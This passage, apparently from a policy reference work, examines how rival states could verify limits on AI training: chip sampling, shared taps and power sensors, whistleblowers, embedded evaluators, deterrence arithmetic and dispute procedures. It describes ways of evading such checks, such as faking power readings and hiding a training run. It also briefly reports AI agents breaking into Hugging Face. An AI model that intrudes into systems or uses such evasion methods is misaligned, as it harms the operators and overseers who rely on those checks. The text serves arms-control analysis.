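Somebody must then compare the pictures with the design, which the chip maker would have to disclose. Baker and colleagues list automating this comparison as an unsolved research problem. Some alterations would not show up in pictures of the wiring. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that changing only the chemical impurities in the silicon could sabotage a chip's random-number generator.

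Dismantling a random sample works well when a factory has altered many chips, just as counting a sample works well when many chips are missing. But if only ten of 100,000 chips contain the hidden circuit, inspectors would have to destroy about 26,000 chips, worth nearly $800 million, to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the ten.

A cheaper precaution is to choose the chips for the shared building at random, after the factory has finished them. If ten of the 100,000 chips are altered, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of them. The factory could improve its odds only by altering more chips, which would make the circuit easier to find.

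Random selection does not help if the designer put a hidden circuit in every chip. In that case, the Verifier can ask the Prover to convert its code to run on a different maker's chips. If the results roughly agree, a hidden circuit in the first maker's chips can't have changed them much. Rounding differences make this comparison less exact. Baker and colleagues also consider simulating the suspect chip in software on trusted machines. An expert they interviewed estimated the computing overhead at around 10,000 times, so this would work only for tiny samples.

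The chip industry's record gives a Verifier little reason to be confident that hardware is secure. Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Flaws in the silicon itself usually remain until someone replaces the chip.

### Making the checking equipment together

Taps and sensors can be much simpler than AI chips, so the two sides have a better chance of understanding them completely. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open design, watch the devices being made and take apart a random sample. Suppose a joint factory makes 400 devices and its host secretly alters 20. If the other side picks 50 at random and dismantles them, it has a better than 90 per cent chance of finding an altered one. Engineers can also use reprogrammable chips, whose function is set after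 manufacture, to make it harder for the chip factory to know which circuits to sabotage.

The Prover guards against leaks by limiting how much each tap can transmit. The Verifier worries that a tap will miss something, so it seals each tap's case and opens a few at random on later visits. Someone might still tamper with a tap between visits and repair the seal convincingly.

Open code lets both sides search for faults, but both can still miss some. In 2024 a Microsoft engineer, Andres Freund, noticed that logging in to a test machine took half a second too long. He traced the delay to a back door in XZ Utils, a free compression program that many internet servers use. A contributor had planted it after more than two years of apparently helpful work. Part of the back door was in the packaged program but not in the public source code. Each state should therefore build the checking program itself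 from the published code and compare the hash of its build with the other's.

The same precaution should apply to updates. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, propose that an agreed group of parties sign off on every change to the rules that such devices enforce. Between two states, both would have to sign, so neither could weaken the checks on its own. Ammann helped write the reports on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the secure-processor design that the article promotes.

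Either state could also block an urgent repair. If engineers found a flaw that allowed one state to forge records, that state would have a reason to withhold its signature. The agreement could address this by treating any device with a known, unrepaired flaw as broken, which would entitle the other side to send inspectors instead.

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse also want the device to stop forbidden computations, because punishment may come too late. But anyone who gained control of such devices could switch off a rival's data centres, so a device that only records is easier for a state to accept.

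### What people notice that devices miss

Taps and sensors cover only the machines they are attached to, but an electrician may know about a building that has no taps. Baker and colleagues describe three ways for a Verifier to learn from people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and the work of national intelligence agencies. All three need little new technology, so states could use them before the taps and sensors are ready.

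People can also reveal tampering with the devices or the existence of a hidden data centre. A hardware expert told Baker and colleagues that changing the design of an existing chip normally requires several approvals and leaves a paper trail, which means many people at the company would know. A state that put a data centre under water to hide it from satellites might need one of the few firms that have built one there, and that firm's staff could disclose the project.

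The more people know about a secret training run, the more likely it is that one of them will report it. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, a model it released in 2023. Suppose a secret run involved as many people, and each had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it within a year. The chance of at least one report would be 1 − 0.995²⁸⁷, or 76 per cent. With a team of 30, it would be 14 per cent.

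Secret teams may become smaller as AI does more of the work. Anthropic staff told outside reviewers in 2026 that AI still mainly assisted the company's researchers and made few fully autonomous contributions (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). Even a highly automated project would need people to build and maintain the data centre. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility of training AI systems that do engineering work to report violations, though the humans in charge could remove that training.

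The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but fear affects a whole team at once. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Israel's nuclear centre in Dimona, gave photographs of it to a British newspaper. Israeli agents abducted him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. Any colleague thinking of doing the same would have seen the risk. Loyalty can deter people just as strongly. An engineer who thinks a secret run protects her country may regard reporting it as treason.

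Baker and colleagues would let employees see some of what their employer has declared and meet the Verifier regularly in person. An engineer who read that her chips had spent March on weather forecasts would know if this was false. Regular meetings also protect her, as long as everyone attends. If only people with something to report asked for a meeting, the security service would know whom to watch. Two ten-minute conversations a year with each of 300 employees would take 100 hours.

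Interviews can expose a lie even when none of the people questioned want to reveal it, because they have to keep their stories consistent with each other. Fear weakens this method too. In late 2002 the United Nations Security Council gave inspectors the right to question Iraqi scientists in private, but many scientists would speak only with an official or a tape recorder in the room. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

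Intelligence agencies can gather evidence without the other state's permission. Baker and colleagues point out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But outsiders can rarely test the agencies' evidence. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the United States relied heavily on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, for its claim that Iraq had mobile germ-weapons laboratories. He had told his story to German intelligence and later admitted inventing it.

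When rival states guard something together, each guard's loyalty to their own state is useful, because a Chinese guard has little reason to help the United States conceal a forbidden run, and vice versa. If a door opens only when one guard from each side agrees, neither guard needs to be unusually honest. A bribe could still work if both guards took it, so the two states should change the pairs often and at short notice.

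### Evaluators inside AI companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His plan starts with outside evaluators who work permanently inside each company. They would have desks, badges, company computers and access comparable to that of internal risk teams, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that they would report incidents and check whether the company follows its stated practices.

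*Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights Amodei's concession that, although Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models and their risks, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". The same problem applies to any declaration that a party writes about itself.

An evaluator who worked among the engineers would be well placed to notice an undeclared training run. She would hear people discuss it at lunch or see a large group of chips disappear from the schedule. She would not need the still immature science of safety testing, because it is much simpler to establish whether 100,000 chips spent a month training a model than whether that model is safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control over AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that researchers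 may learn little about other settings from test results.

But evaluators can work only where a company lets them in. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, though Anthropic chose to admit evaluators and a bank has no such choice about its supervisors. The White House accord that leading AI companies signed in September includes independent evaluation, but it is voluntary and does not explain how evaluations should work.

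Anthropic and OpenAI had both promised evaluators freedom to publish, but two people told Reuters (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*) that the companies were seeking strict editorial control as recently as 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it sought only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Both companies worry that evaluators could take secrets to competitors.

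#### What happened when METR looked inside

An outside reviewer can contradict the company it reviews. In May, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR, 2026), an American non-profit, found that the section on AI research in an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's criticisms included the small sample and the framing of a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on.

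From August to October 2026, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, in a project separate from the embedded evaluators that Amodei had promised. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae, METR also reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so the public had to trust METR's judgment more than was ideal.

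Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other companies go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That may be a good reason for the redactions, but readers then have to rely on METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

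A reviewer can depend on a company without taking its money. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models (NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*). In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research planned a two-day investigation at OpenAI, but it took six days over three visits, and they received the more complete records only on the last visit. Reuters reports that both groups stood by their findings. They also said that when drafting and redacting, they took into account the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators after future incidents.

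Employees can also come under pressure. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would make an evaluator less likely to hear about a secret run.

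More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter asking for evaluators to have broad access, control over their own findings and protection from retaliation. Governments could go further by paying evaluators from a common levy on AI companies and assigning them by lot, so that no company chooses its own evaluator. Evaluators could also deposit a cryptographic commitment to each unredacted report and let a second team read the full text later to check whether the company had removed trade secrets or bad news.

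#### Embedded evaluators between rival states

A report by American evaluators on an American company would probably not reassure Beijing. The technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that Chinese regulators can inspect training data and algorithms, but that current Chinese rules give outside evaluators no continuing role inside a laboratory. He also pointed out that Amodei combines his proposal with measures to preserve the American lead, such as blocking chip sales to China, so Beijing will judge it partly as a competitive move.

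States could include people from both countries, or from neutral ones, in the evaluation teams. But companies that fear leaks to a domestic competitor will resist evaluators from a rival power much more strongly. Evaluators at Anthropic or OpenAI would also see nothing of a military data centre. If a state makes a claim about all of its training, evaluators can help check the training done by the largest companies, but the Verifier needs other evidence for the rest.

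### Why separate checks should fail separately

Suppose three checks each have a 50 per cent chance of catching the same secret run. If they fail for unrelated reasons, all three will miss it one time in eight, so together they catch 87.5 per cent of such runs. But if all three miss the same runs, together they catch only 50 per cent, and two of them are a waste of money.

A shared supplier can cause much of this loss. Suppose all three checks use equipment from one company, and there is a 30 per cent chance that the cheating state secretly controls that company and can stop its equipment from detecting anything. The chance of detection then falls from 87.5 per cent to 61 per cent (0.7 × 87.5). Adding a fourth check with the same company's equipment would raise it only to 66 per cent, while buying the equipment for one of the three checks from a trustworthy second company would raise it to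 76 per cent. In the opening example, an agreement in which a secret lead was worth 9 needed a detection rate above 75 per cent, so changing one supplier could make that agreement possible.

Some shared weaknesses are harder to see. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. One uses network taps and another uses power sensors, but both would probably send their data to trusted machines for analysis, so one flaw in those machines could defeat both. Two intelligence agencies that report the same hidden site may be relying on the same informant. If a single team of experts approved every device, its mistakes would affect all of them.

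Checks that rely on people work unusually well alongside checks that rely on devices. To fool a power sensor, a state needs engineers who know how to do it, technicians who carry it out and managers who approve it. Any of them could become a whistleblower, so trying to fool the sensor makes the checks that rely on people more likely to succeed.

### Testing the instruments together

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the treaty remained unratified for years while the United States argued that it could not measure Soviet explosions accurately enough. The Soviets preferred distant seismographs, while the Americans wanted to bury a cable near the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushed the cable.

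The United States and the Soviet Union settled much of the argument by trying both methods, the cable and the seismographs, in the Joint Verification Experiment. In August 1988 Soviet scientists took measurements at an American test in Nevada, and in September American scientists did the same at a Soviet test in Kazakhstan. Each side handled its own instruments at the other's most secret sites, and each could compare the cable's result with the seismographs' reading of the same explosion. In 1990 the two governments agreed on new verification rules that included both methods, and the treaty took effect that December. The experiment gave both sides' experts the same data to argue about, though it did not prove that every later measurement would be honest.

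For AI, the two states could run a training job of known size in each other's data centres and see whether their taps and sensors gave the right total. Then one side could hide a second job among the permitted work, and the other could try to find it.

In an open letter on 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to build technical and political tools for deliberately controlling the pace of AI progress. They wrote that the world lacks such tools (TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic apre i test sui suoi LLM a valutatori esterni*). The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", had 1,224 signatures a day after it appeared, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The number of signatures later rose to 1,386. The letter is good evidence that people who build AI want the option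 of slowing down, but it does not show that the tools will work.

Two companies have begun building verification systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR, a method of checking a model's answers, on a single rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Amodo has not yet reported results for the whole system, and its hashing equipment passed some tests and failed others.

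Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a second project, in a government-funded research institute. Lucid is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each, which will keep doing their ordinary work. The equipment has to show where the chips are, how people use them and which model is loaded. The institute's experts will then attack it, for example by faking power readings, forging the chips' signed reports or opening the cases. Lucid will not see the attack plan in advance, and the parties agree before the tests to publish the results, including failures.

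Lucid aims to estimate computation from power use to within 10 per cent. Achieving that on 16 chips would be useful, but the running example needs greater accuracy because a forbidden run would take only about 8 per cent of the chips' yearly capacity. Random errors would partly cancel out over many chips and months, but an operator who learned how to make every sensor read 10 per cent low could hide the run.

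Both companies could profit if governments decide that verification is feasible and buy equipment for it, which is a reason to discount their confidence somewhat. They are fairly open about the gaps, however. Lucid writes that its system is not good enough for a treaty and that nobody has solved how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites a progress report in which Amodo rates several necessary parts as not on track, including secure machines for rerunning jobs and proof that taps are correctly installed. According to the same report, independent testers have not started attacking the rerunning system.

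A test by a research institute is also milder than an attack by a great power, which would have more money and would not publish what it found. If China and the United States tested equipment together, each would be tempted to keep its best attack secret for later use. But each would have to assume that its rival had found the same flaw and might already be using it to hide a violation, so a state that cared more about catching its rival than about cheating would report the flaw.

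### Whose honesty matters after all this

Verifiable claims reduce the need to trust a particular leader, but states must then trust many less prominent people. This is still an improvement, because a state can supply many of those people itself. The United States can have its own engineers dismantle the taps, its own programmers write the checking code and its own guards watch the door, and China can do the same. The United States then depends less on Chinese honesty and more on the competence of its own experts.

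Unlike a president's sincerity, the competence of a Verifier's inspectors and machines can be tested with staged violations. The Verifier could arrange harmless ones, such as a missing chip or an altered log, and count how many were noticed. Airport security has been tested in a similar way. In 2015 American media reported that undercover officials had carried mock weapons and explosives through screening in 67 of 70 attempts. The result was alarming, but it showed the government what to repair.

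States can rely most on procedures, and least on people, in declared data centres, where both sides can examine the equipment and repeat the checks. They depend much more on people when searching for hidden sites, because the best clue may be the word of one frightened technician. Leaders can also stop verification altogether, as Putin did with New START.

Other countries are in a weaker position than the United States and China because most cannot send their own experts to take the devices apart. Baker and colleagues suggest that such a country could rely on the United States and China to catch each other's violations, since each has a strong interest in doing so. That works as long as the two remain rivals. If they agreed to overlook each other's violations, a third country would need its own people in the shared building to find out.

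## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

Even well-tested instruments sometimes give results that nobody can explain, such as a rerun that doesn't match or a week when a tenth of the chips' time is unaccounted for. A government then has to decide whether it has found a violation. Before it signs an agreement, it also has to decide how many missed violations it can tolerate. Engineers can estimate how often a check fails, but how much failure to accept is a political judgment, as it was in 1963 when Washington and Moscow argued over whether to allow three inspections or seven.

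Verification cannot provide certainty. Harack and colleagues recall that in 1988 the American secretary of state, George Shultz, testified that the INF Treaty's layers of procedures would work, but conceded that "there is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification".

### How much detection deters cheating

Harack and colleagues plan for what cryptographers call a covert adversary, which follows the rules only as far as it could be caught breaking them. Suppose such a state would gain *G* by cheating undetected and lose *L* if the other side caught it, both compared with keeping the agreement. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*)*G* − *pL* on average. The state does better by complying when that is less than zero:

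(1 − *p*)*G* < *pL*

*G* < *p*(*G* + *L*)

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

With *G* = 10 and *L* = 30, *p* must exceed 10/40, or 25 per cent. The same rule applies to the first example in this reference, where a secret lead was worth 5, restraint 3 and an open race 1. *G* and *L* were both 2 there, so *p* had to exceed one half.

Checks that catch just over one violation in four are enough here because the loss is three times the gain. A heavier penalty can make up for weaker detection. If *L* were 90, a 10 per cent chance of detection would be enough.

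But detection deters cheating only if a penalty follows. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, argued in a 1961 article called "After Detection—What?" that a government tempted to cheat considers what its opponent will do after detecting the violation. Suppose the checks catch 60 per cent of violations, but the injured state responds to only one in three of those because it fears a crisis or wants to protect a trade deal. The chance of a penalty is then 20 per cent, below the 25 per cent required to make cheating a bad bet.

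Deterrence also depends on how likely a state thinks it is to be caught. If it puts the chance of detection at 15 per cent when the real figure is 40, it will cheat, even though a public demonstration of the Verifier's instruments might have prevented the violation.

### When a lead might be permanent

Cheating could bring a much larger gain if the winner of a race in AI could stay ahead for good. With *L* still at 30, a gain of 1,000 raises the required chance of detection to 97 per cent, and a gain of 10,000 raises it to 99.7 per cent. Even a small chance of a permanent lead matters. If a government sees a 1 per cent chance that cheating will bring a gain of 10,000 and otherwise expects the usual 10, its average gain is about 110, and *p* must exceed 79 per cent.

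The loss from being caught may shrink at the same time, because a state that had won a decisive lead would have little to fear from sanctions. If a state stood to gain 1,000 by cheating undetected, an 80 per cent chance of detection would deter it only if the loss from being caught exceeded 250. Imposing a loss that large might require a military strike. The threat of a strike is hard to believe, and carrying it out would be catastrophic if the accusation were wrong.

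Drafters have more control over the gain. They can set the limit well below the model size they fear, so that no single violation is decisive. Suppose a lasting lead takes ten successive forbidden training runs, and the Verifier has an independent 25 per cent chance of catching each one. The Verifier's chance of catching at least one is then 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or about 94 per cent. That is far better than 25 per cent, but still slightly short of the 97 per cent needed to deter a gain of 1,000.

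### What an alarm means

Deterrence depends on how many violations the checks catch, but a government that receives an alarm needs to know how likely that alarm is to be true.

Suppose a state thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the other state is cheating in any given quarter. The checks detect 90 per cent of violations and raise a false alarm in 5 per cent of the quarters without one. On average, 50 out of 1,000 quarters will contain a violation, and the checks will catch 45 of them. The other 950 quarters will produce 47.5 false alarms. So 45 of the 92.5 alarms, or about 49 per cent, will be real.

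The absence of an alarm is more informative. In this example, the checks miss five violations and raise no alarm in 902.5 compliant quarters, so after a quarter with no alarm, the chance that a violation occurred falls from 5 per cent to about 0.6 per cent.

Officials who begin with different suspicions will draw different conclusions from the same alarm, even if they all reason correctly. An official who thought the chance of cheating was 1 per cent should raise that estimate to 15 per cent after the alarm, and one who thought it was 50 per cent should raise it to 95 per cent. If a quarter passes without an alarm, the second official should still put the chance at nearly 10 per cent. Successful deterrence makes the problem worse, because a larger share of alarms are false when violations are rarer.

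A second check helps if it fails for reasons unrelated to the first. If the chance of a violation again starts at 5 per cent, an alarm from the first check raises it to 49 per cent. A second check with the same error rates then raises it to 94 per cent if it also gives an alarm, or lowers it to 9 per cent if it doesn't.

The Verifier can also make its instruments less sensitive. Suppose a stricter setting catches only 60 per cent of violations but raises a false alarm in just 0.5 per cent of honest quarters. An alarm is then right 86 per cent of the time, and the detection rate is still more than enough if deterrence requires only 25 per cent. A Verifier that has to catch 97 per cent of violations cannot use that setting. If reaching 97 per cent meant false alarms in 30 per cent of honest quarters, only about one alarm in seven would be real. The fear of a permanent lead therefore makes cheating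 more tempting and, by raising the detection rate needed to deter it, makes alarms less believable.

How sure a government needs to be depends on what it plans to do. Let *F* be the harm of acting against an innocent state and *M* the harm of ignoring a guilty one. Acting is the better choice when the chance of a violation exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*). If wrongly leaving the agreement would do 30 units of harm and ignoring a real violation would do 10, a government should be more than 75 per cent sure of a violation before it leaves. Asking a question might do only 1 unit of harm if the other side is innocent, so a chance of about 9 per cent is enough. An alarm that is right 49 per cent of the time justifies asking a question but not leaving the agreement.

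### From a query to an agreed consequence

In 1973 American satellites photographed new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile fields, which would have broken the SALT freeze if they were for missiles. The United States raised the matter in the joint commission that the two governments had set up for such cases, and the Soviets replied that the silos were hardened launch-control posts. After more discussion and reviewing its intelligence again, Washington accepted the explanation and closed the case in 1977. By going to the commission first, it avoided making a false accusation in public.

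For AI, War on the Rocks imagines a jointly run technical secretariat that compares records of chip use with the chip inventories and other monitoring. It would ask for managed access when the evidence pointed to a violation. The parties would have agreed beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what follows from one. A procedure on those lines might have five steps. The deadlines here are illustrative:

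1. **Query, day 1.** The Verifier describes the discrepancy in private, for example that 9 per cent of one site's chip time is unexplained, and asks for a reason within 24 hours. Privacy matters because a government that has made a public accusation will find it hard to accept an innocent answer.
2. **Further data, days 2 to 4.** The Prover brings repair logs and saved records to the shared data centre, and the Verifier chooses extra segments of work to rerun. Harack and colleagues suggest having more than one neutral facility, so that a second can check a disputed result.
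3. **Managed access, days 5 to 7.** Inspectors visit the racks in question, and the host may cover unrelated equipment, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention.
4. **Joint commission, days 8 to 10.** Engineers and officials from both states examine the same data and write down what they agree on and what they don't. Neither side can extend the deadline alone.
5. **Agreed consequence, from day 11.** The response depends on the finding. For a lost record it might be daily reports from that site for a year, and for an oversized training run the other state might gain the right to train just as large a model itself.

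The injured state can carry out that last remedy without the violator's cooperation. An order to delete the forbidden model would rely on assurances from a state that had just broken the agreement.

The agreement should also specify what happens to the disputed job during the investigation. If the job continues, the Prover gains from every delay. Pausing it would remove the incentive to delay and, at the false-alarm rate above, would interrupt an honest state about once in five years. Data-centre owners will still complain, and a hostile Verifier might invent suspicions to interrupt its rival's work or look around its buildings. A yearly quota of pauses and visits would limit this, while queries could remain unlimited.

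The ten days may end with the commission split. If the Prover has refused to cooperate at any of the first three steps, that is already a breach under the kind of clause Baker and colleagues suggest. The case is harder if the Prover cooperates fully and still can't explain the gap. Drafters could attach a mild consequence to this outcome, such as extra sensors, and count a second unexplained gap within a year more heavily. Otherwise each government will have to choose between doing nothing and leaving the agreement.

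### Detection in time to respond

In 1988, Paul Nitze, who had negotiated with the Soviets on missiles, gave the Senate a standard for effective verification. If the other side broke the treaty in a militarily significant way, the United States should find out early enough to respond and deny the other side the benefit of the violation.

How much time this allows depends on the technology. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, where the 1972 treaty on missile defence prohibited early-warning radars. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit the violation until 1989. The six-year dispute did the United States little harm because the radar was still unfinished.

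A training run is too short for such patience. In the running example, 100,000 chips reach the limit of 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days. With weekly reports, the Verifier may notice the gap on day 7 and finish the ten-day procedure on day 17, when the run is 59 per cent complete. If the other state starts its own run that day with the same number of chips, it finishes 17 days behind. If it first needs three months to reassemble its chips and staff, it finishes 107 days behind. With monthly reports, the Verifier would see the first sign of trouble only after the forbidden model was complete.

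According to War on the Rocks, exchanging warnings is attractive only when neither side expects a small, temporary lead to produce a lasting monopoly. A government that thinks 17 days could be decisive will find none of these timetables good enough, but one that thinks it would take years to turn a lead into military power can accept even 107 days.

The estimate of *p* should also exclude discoveries that come too late for a response. The hidden site with 8,000 chips had a 46 per cent chance of discovery during its year-long run, at 5 per cent a month. If the injured state needs three months to prepare its response, only discoveries in the first nine months count, and the chance of discovery in time is 37 per cent. That still meets the 25 per cent standard but falls far short of the 79 per cent needed when a permanent lead is a remote possibility.

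A state can improve its position without better sensors by preparing to respond faster. It could keep a training plan, a team and a set of chips ready. Its rival may find those preparations alarming, so the agreement would have to openly allow them on both sides.

### Who decides and who enforces

Enforcing an agreement requires establishing the facts, judging whether they amount to a breach, and acting on that judgment. Two states can do all of this between themselves or hand part of it to an international body.

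| | Bilateral checking | International body |
|---|---|---|
| Who examines the evidence | Experts from the two states | The body's own staff, from many countries |
| Secret intelligence | Each state can use its own | States have to share it first |
| Who decides on a breach | Each government for itself, after a joint commission | A vote of member states |
| Who enforces | The injured state | Member states, or the UN Security Council |
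| Main weakness | Deadlock, and little evidence for other countries | Delay, leaks and political voting |

Nuclear safeguards show how long the international route can take. In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites in Iran. The IAEA's inspectors investigated, but only its board of 35 governments could formally find Iran in non-compliance, which it did in September 2005. The Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, more than four years after the revelation.

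The Security Council could not enforce an agreement between the United States and China, because either could veto action against itself. The injured state would have to respond alone or with its allies, for example by resuming its own training, restricting trade or leaving the agreement. Baker and colleagues recommend that several parties approve any enforcement action carried out through the checking equipment, such as switching off chips remotely. This is a sensible guard against abuse, but applying the same rule to every response would let the accused state block its own punishment.

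An international body could still make the facts more believable to everyone else. For example, the Netherlands and Taiwan, which control parts of the chip supply chain, would be more willing to cut off a violator if a neutral staff had confirmed the evidence. A reasonable compromise would be for a small secretariat to report what the instruments showed, while each government kept the right to judge whether it was a breach.

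The United States and China both need officials who understand the evidence and have the authority to act on it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that neither country has yet combined that expertise with that authority. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests advanced models but cannot regulate them, while the security agencies have authority but are not set up to do that testing. China lacks a clearly empowered body to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the 2024 Geneva talks, which did not survive the change of American president, and the paper partly blames this gap. It concludes that an endorsement by leaders "produces a channel rather than a process" unless institutions with both expertise and authority are in place.

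The planned channel for AI incidents has the same gap. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make AI companies report serious incidents at home. They would then need an agreed threshold for telling each other, and probably technical staff to run the system. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the text defines an incident and who sits at each end of the channel. In the same article, the researcher Christopher LaRoche points out that it is unclear how one government would assure the other that an intrusion by AI agents into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure was not a deliberate attack.

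### Whether governments want to know

Harack et al. and Baker et al. think better checking tools give states more agreements to choose from. The deterrence condition supports this view, as the opening example showed.

Baker and colleagues add that lawmakers in both countries appear to have backed away from stricter AI rules, partly for fear of falling behind. Confidence that the other country was also being careful could ease that fear. They also see a commercial benefit, because a government that could check how foreign buyers used its chips might not need to ban sales to whole countries. Political will can also change fast, and they cite the cooperation after the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 as evidence that severe threats can bring even rivals together. After a comparable shock involving AI, governments would have to work with whatever tools engineers had already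 built and tested.

War on the Rocks replies that verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint. The condition also supports this. Suppose the leading state expects to win an open race and values it at 4, while restraint is worth 3 and a secret lead 5. Being caught would then leave it 1 better off than restraint, so *L* is −1, *G* is 2, and *p* would have to exceed 200 per cent, which no instrument can achieve. A state that is behind may welcome monitoring because it weakens the leader's advantage, but the leader has no incentive to take part for the same reason.

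One answer to this comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, whom Harack and colleagues quote. He wrote in 1960 that a nation close to an overwhelming surprise weapon may have reason to give it up, to forestall a desperate enemy's attack. If the race in the example carried a 10 per cent chance of a war in which the leader would lose 30, its value would fall from 4 to 1, and restraint would again be the better choice. The disagreement is therefore largely about how the leader judges the dangers of winning. Verification can't convince a confident president that those dangers are real, though it can show a frightened rival that no decisive weapon is on the way.

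Donald Trump has been confident in public. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters after the September summit, according to CBS News. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November, he said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reports. The next day, back in Washington, he announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because superintelligence "may be too super". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody has announced what the guardrails would contain or how the two countries would apply them. His positions in Shenzhen and Washington are compatible if he objects to global rules but not to a bargain between two leaders. He also told Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", according to NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans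 On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War*, but he has only two years left in office.

Chinese officials speak more warmly of cooperation. In May the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China and the United States, as the two leading AI powers, needed to work together to develop and govern the technology for the benefit of all, according to Xinhua. His statement does not mention limits or inspections. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) credits that month's Beijing summit with a new vision of "strategic stability" between the two countries and a more pragmatic treatment of AI. Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told CBS News that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms suggests an effort to make stability less dependent on the two leaders. Zhu Feng of Nanjing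 University was less hopeful, telling NDTV that the Shenzhen meeting would not change America's basic choice to compete with China.

China has given up little by supporting cooperation so far, because a country that is behind gains from slowing the leader. Willingness to let American inspectors into a Chinese data centre would be better evidence, but China's public statements do not make clear whether it would allow this. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, says that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which would also weaken its interest in a freeze. VOA reports that he told a panel that the modest results of September may be close to the most the two countries can achieve given their current relationship. Campbell (2026), in *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, likewise considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees an opening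 for cooperation on the most dangerous risks.

Even a president who wanted an agreement would have to defend it at home. War on the Rocks describes a loop in which stronger checks expose more secrets, protecting those secrets leaves some doubt, and domestic opponents use the doubt to demand still stronger checks. The official who started at 50 per cent suspicion, and was still nearly 10 per cent suspicious after a clean report, could make that demand in good faith, but others will make it because they never wanted the agreement.

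The US Senate has not always required complete verification. In 1988 it approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5, after Shultz had conceded that complete verification was impossible. But in 1999 it rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests by 51 votes to 48, when approval needed a two-thirds majority. Seismology had improved enormously since 1963, but opponents argued that very small explosions could still escape detection. They also thought that the United States might need to test its own weapons again, an objection that better detection could not have resolved.
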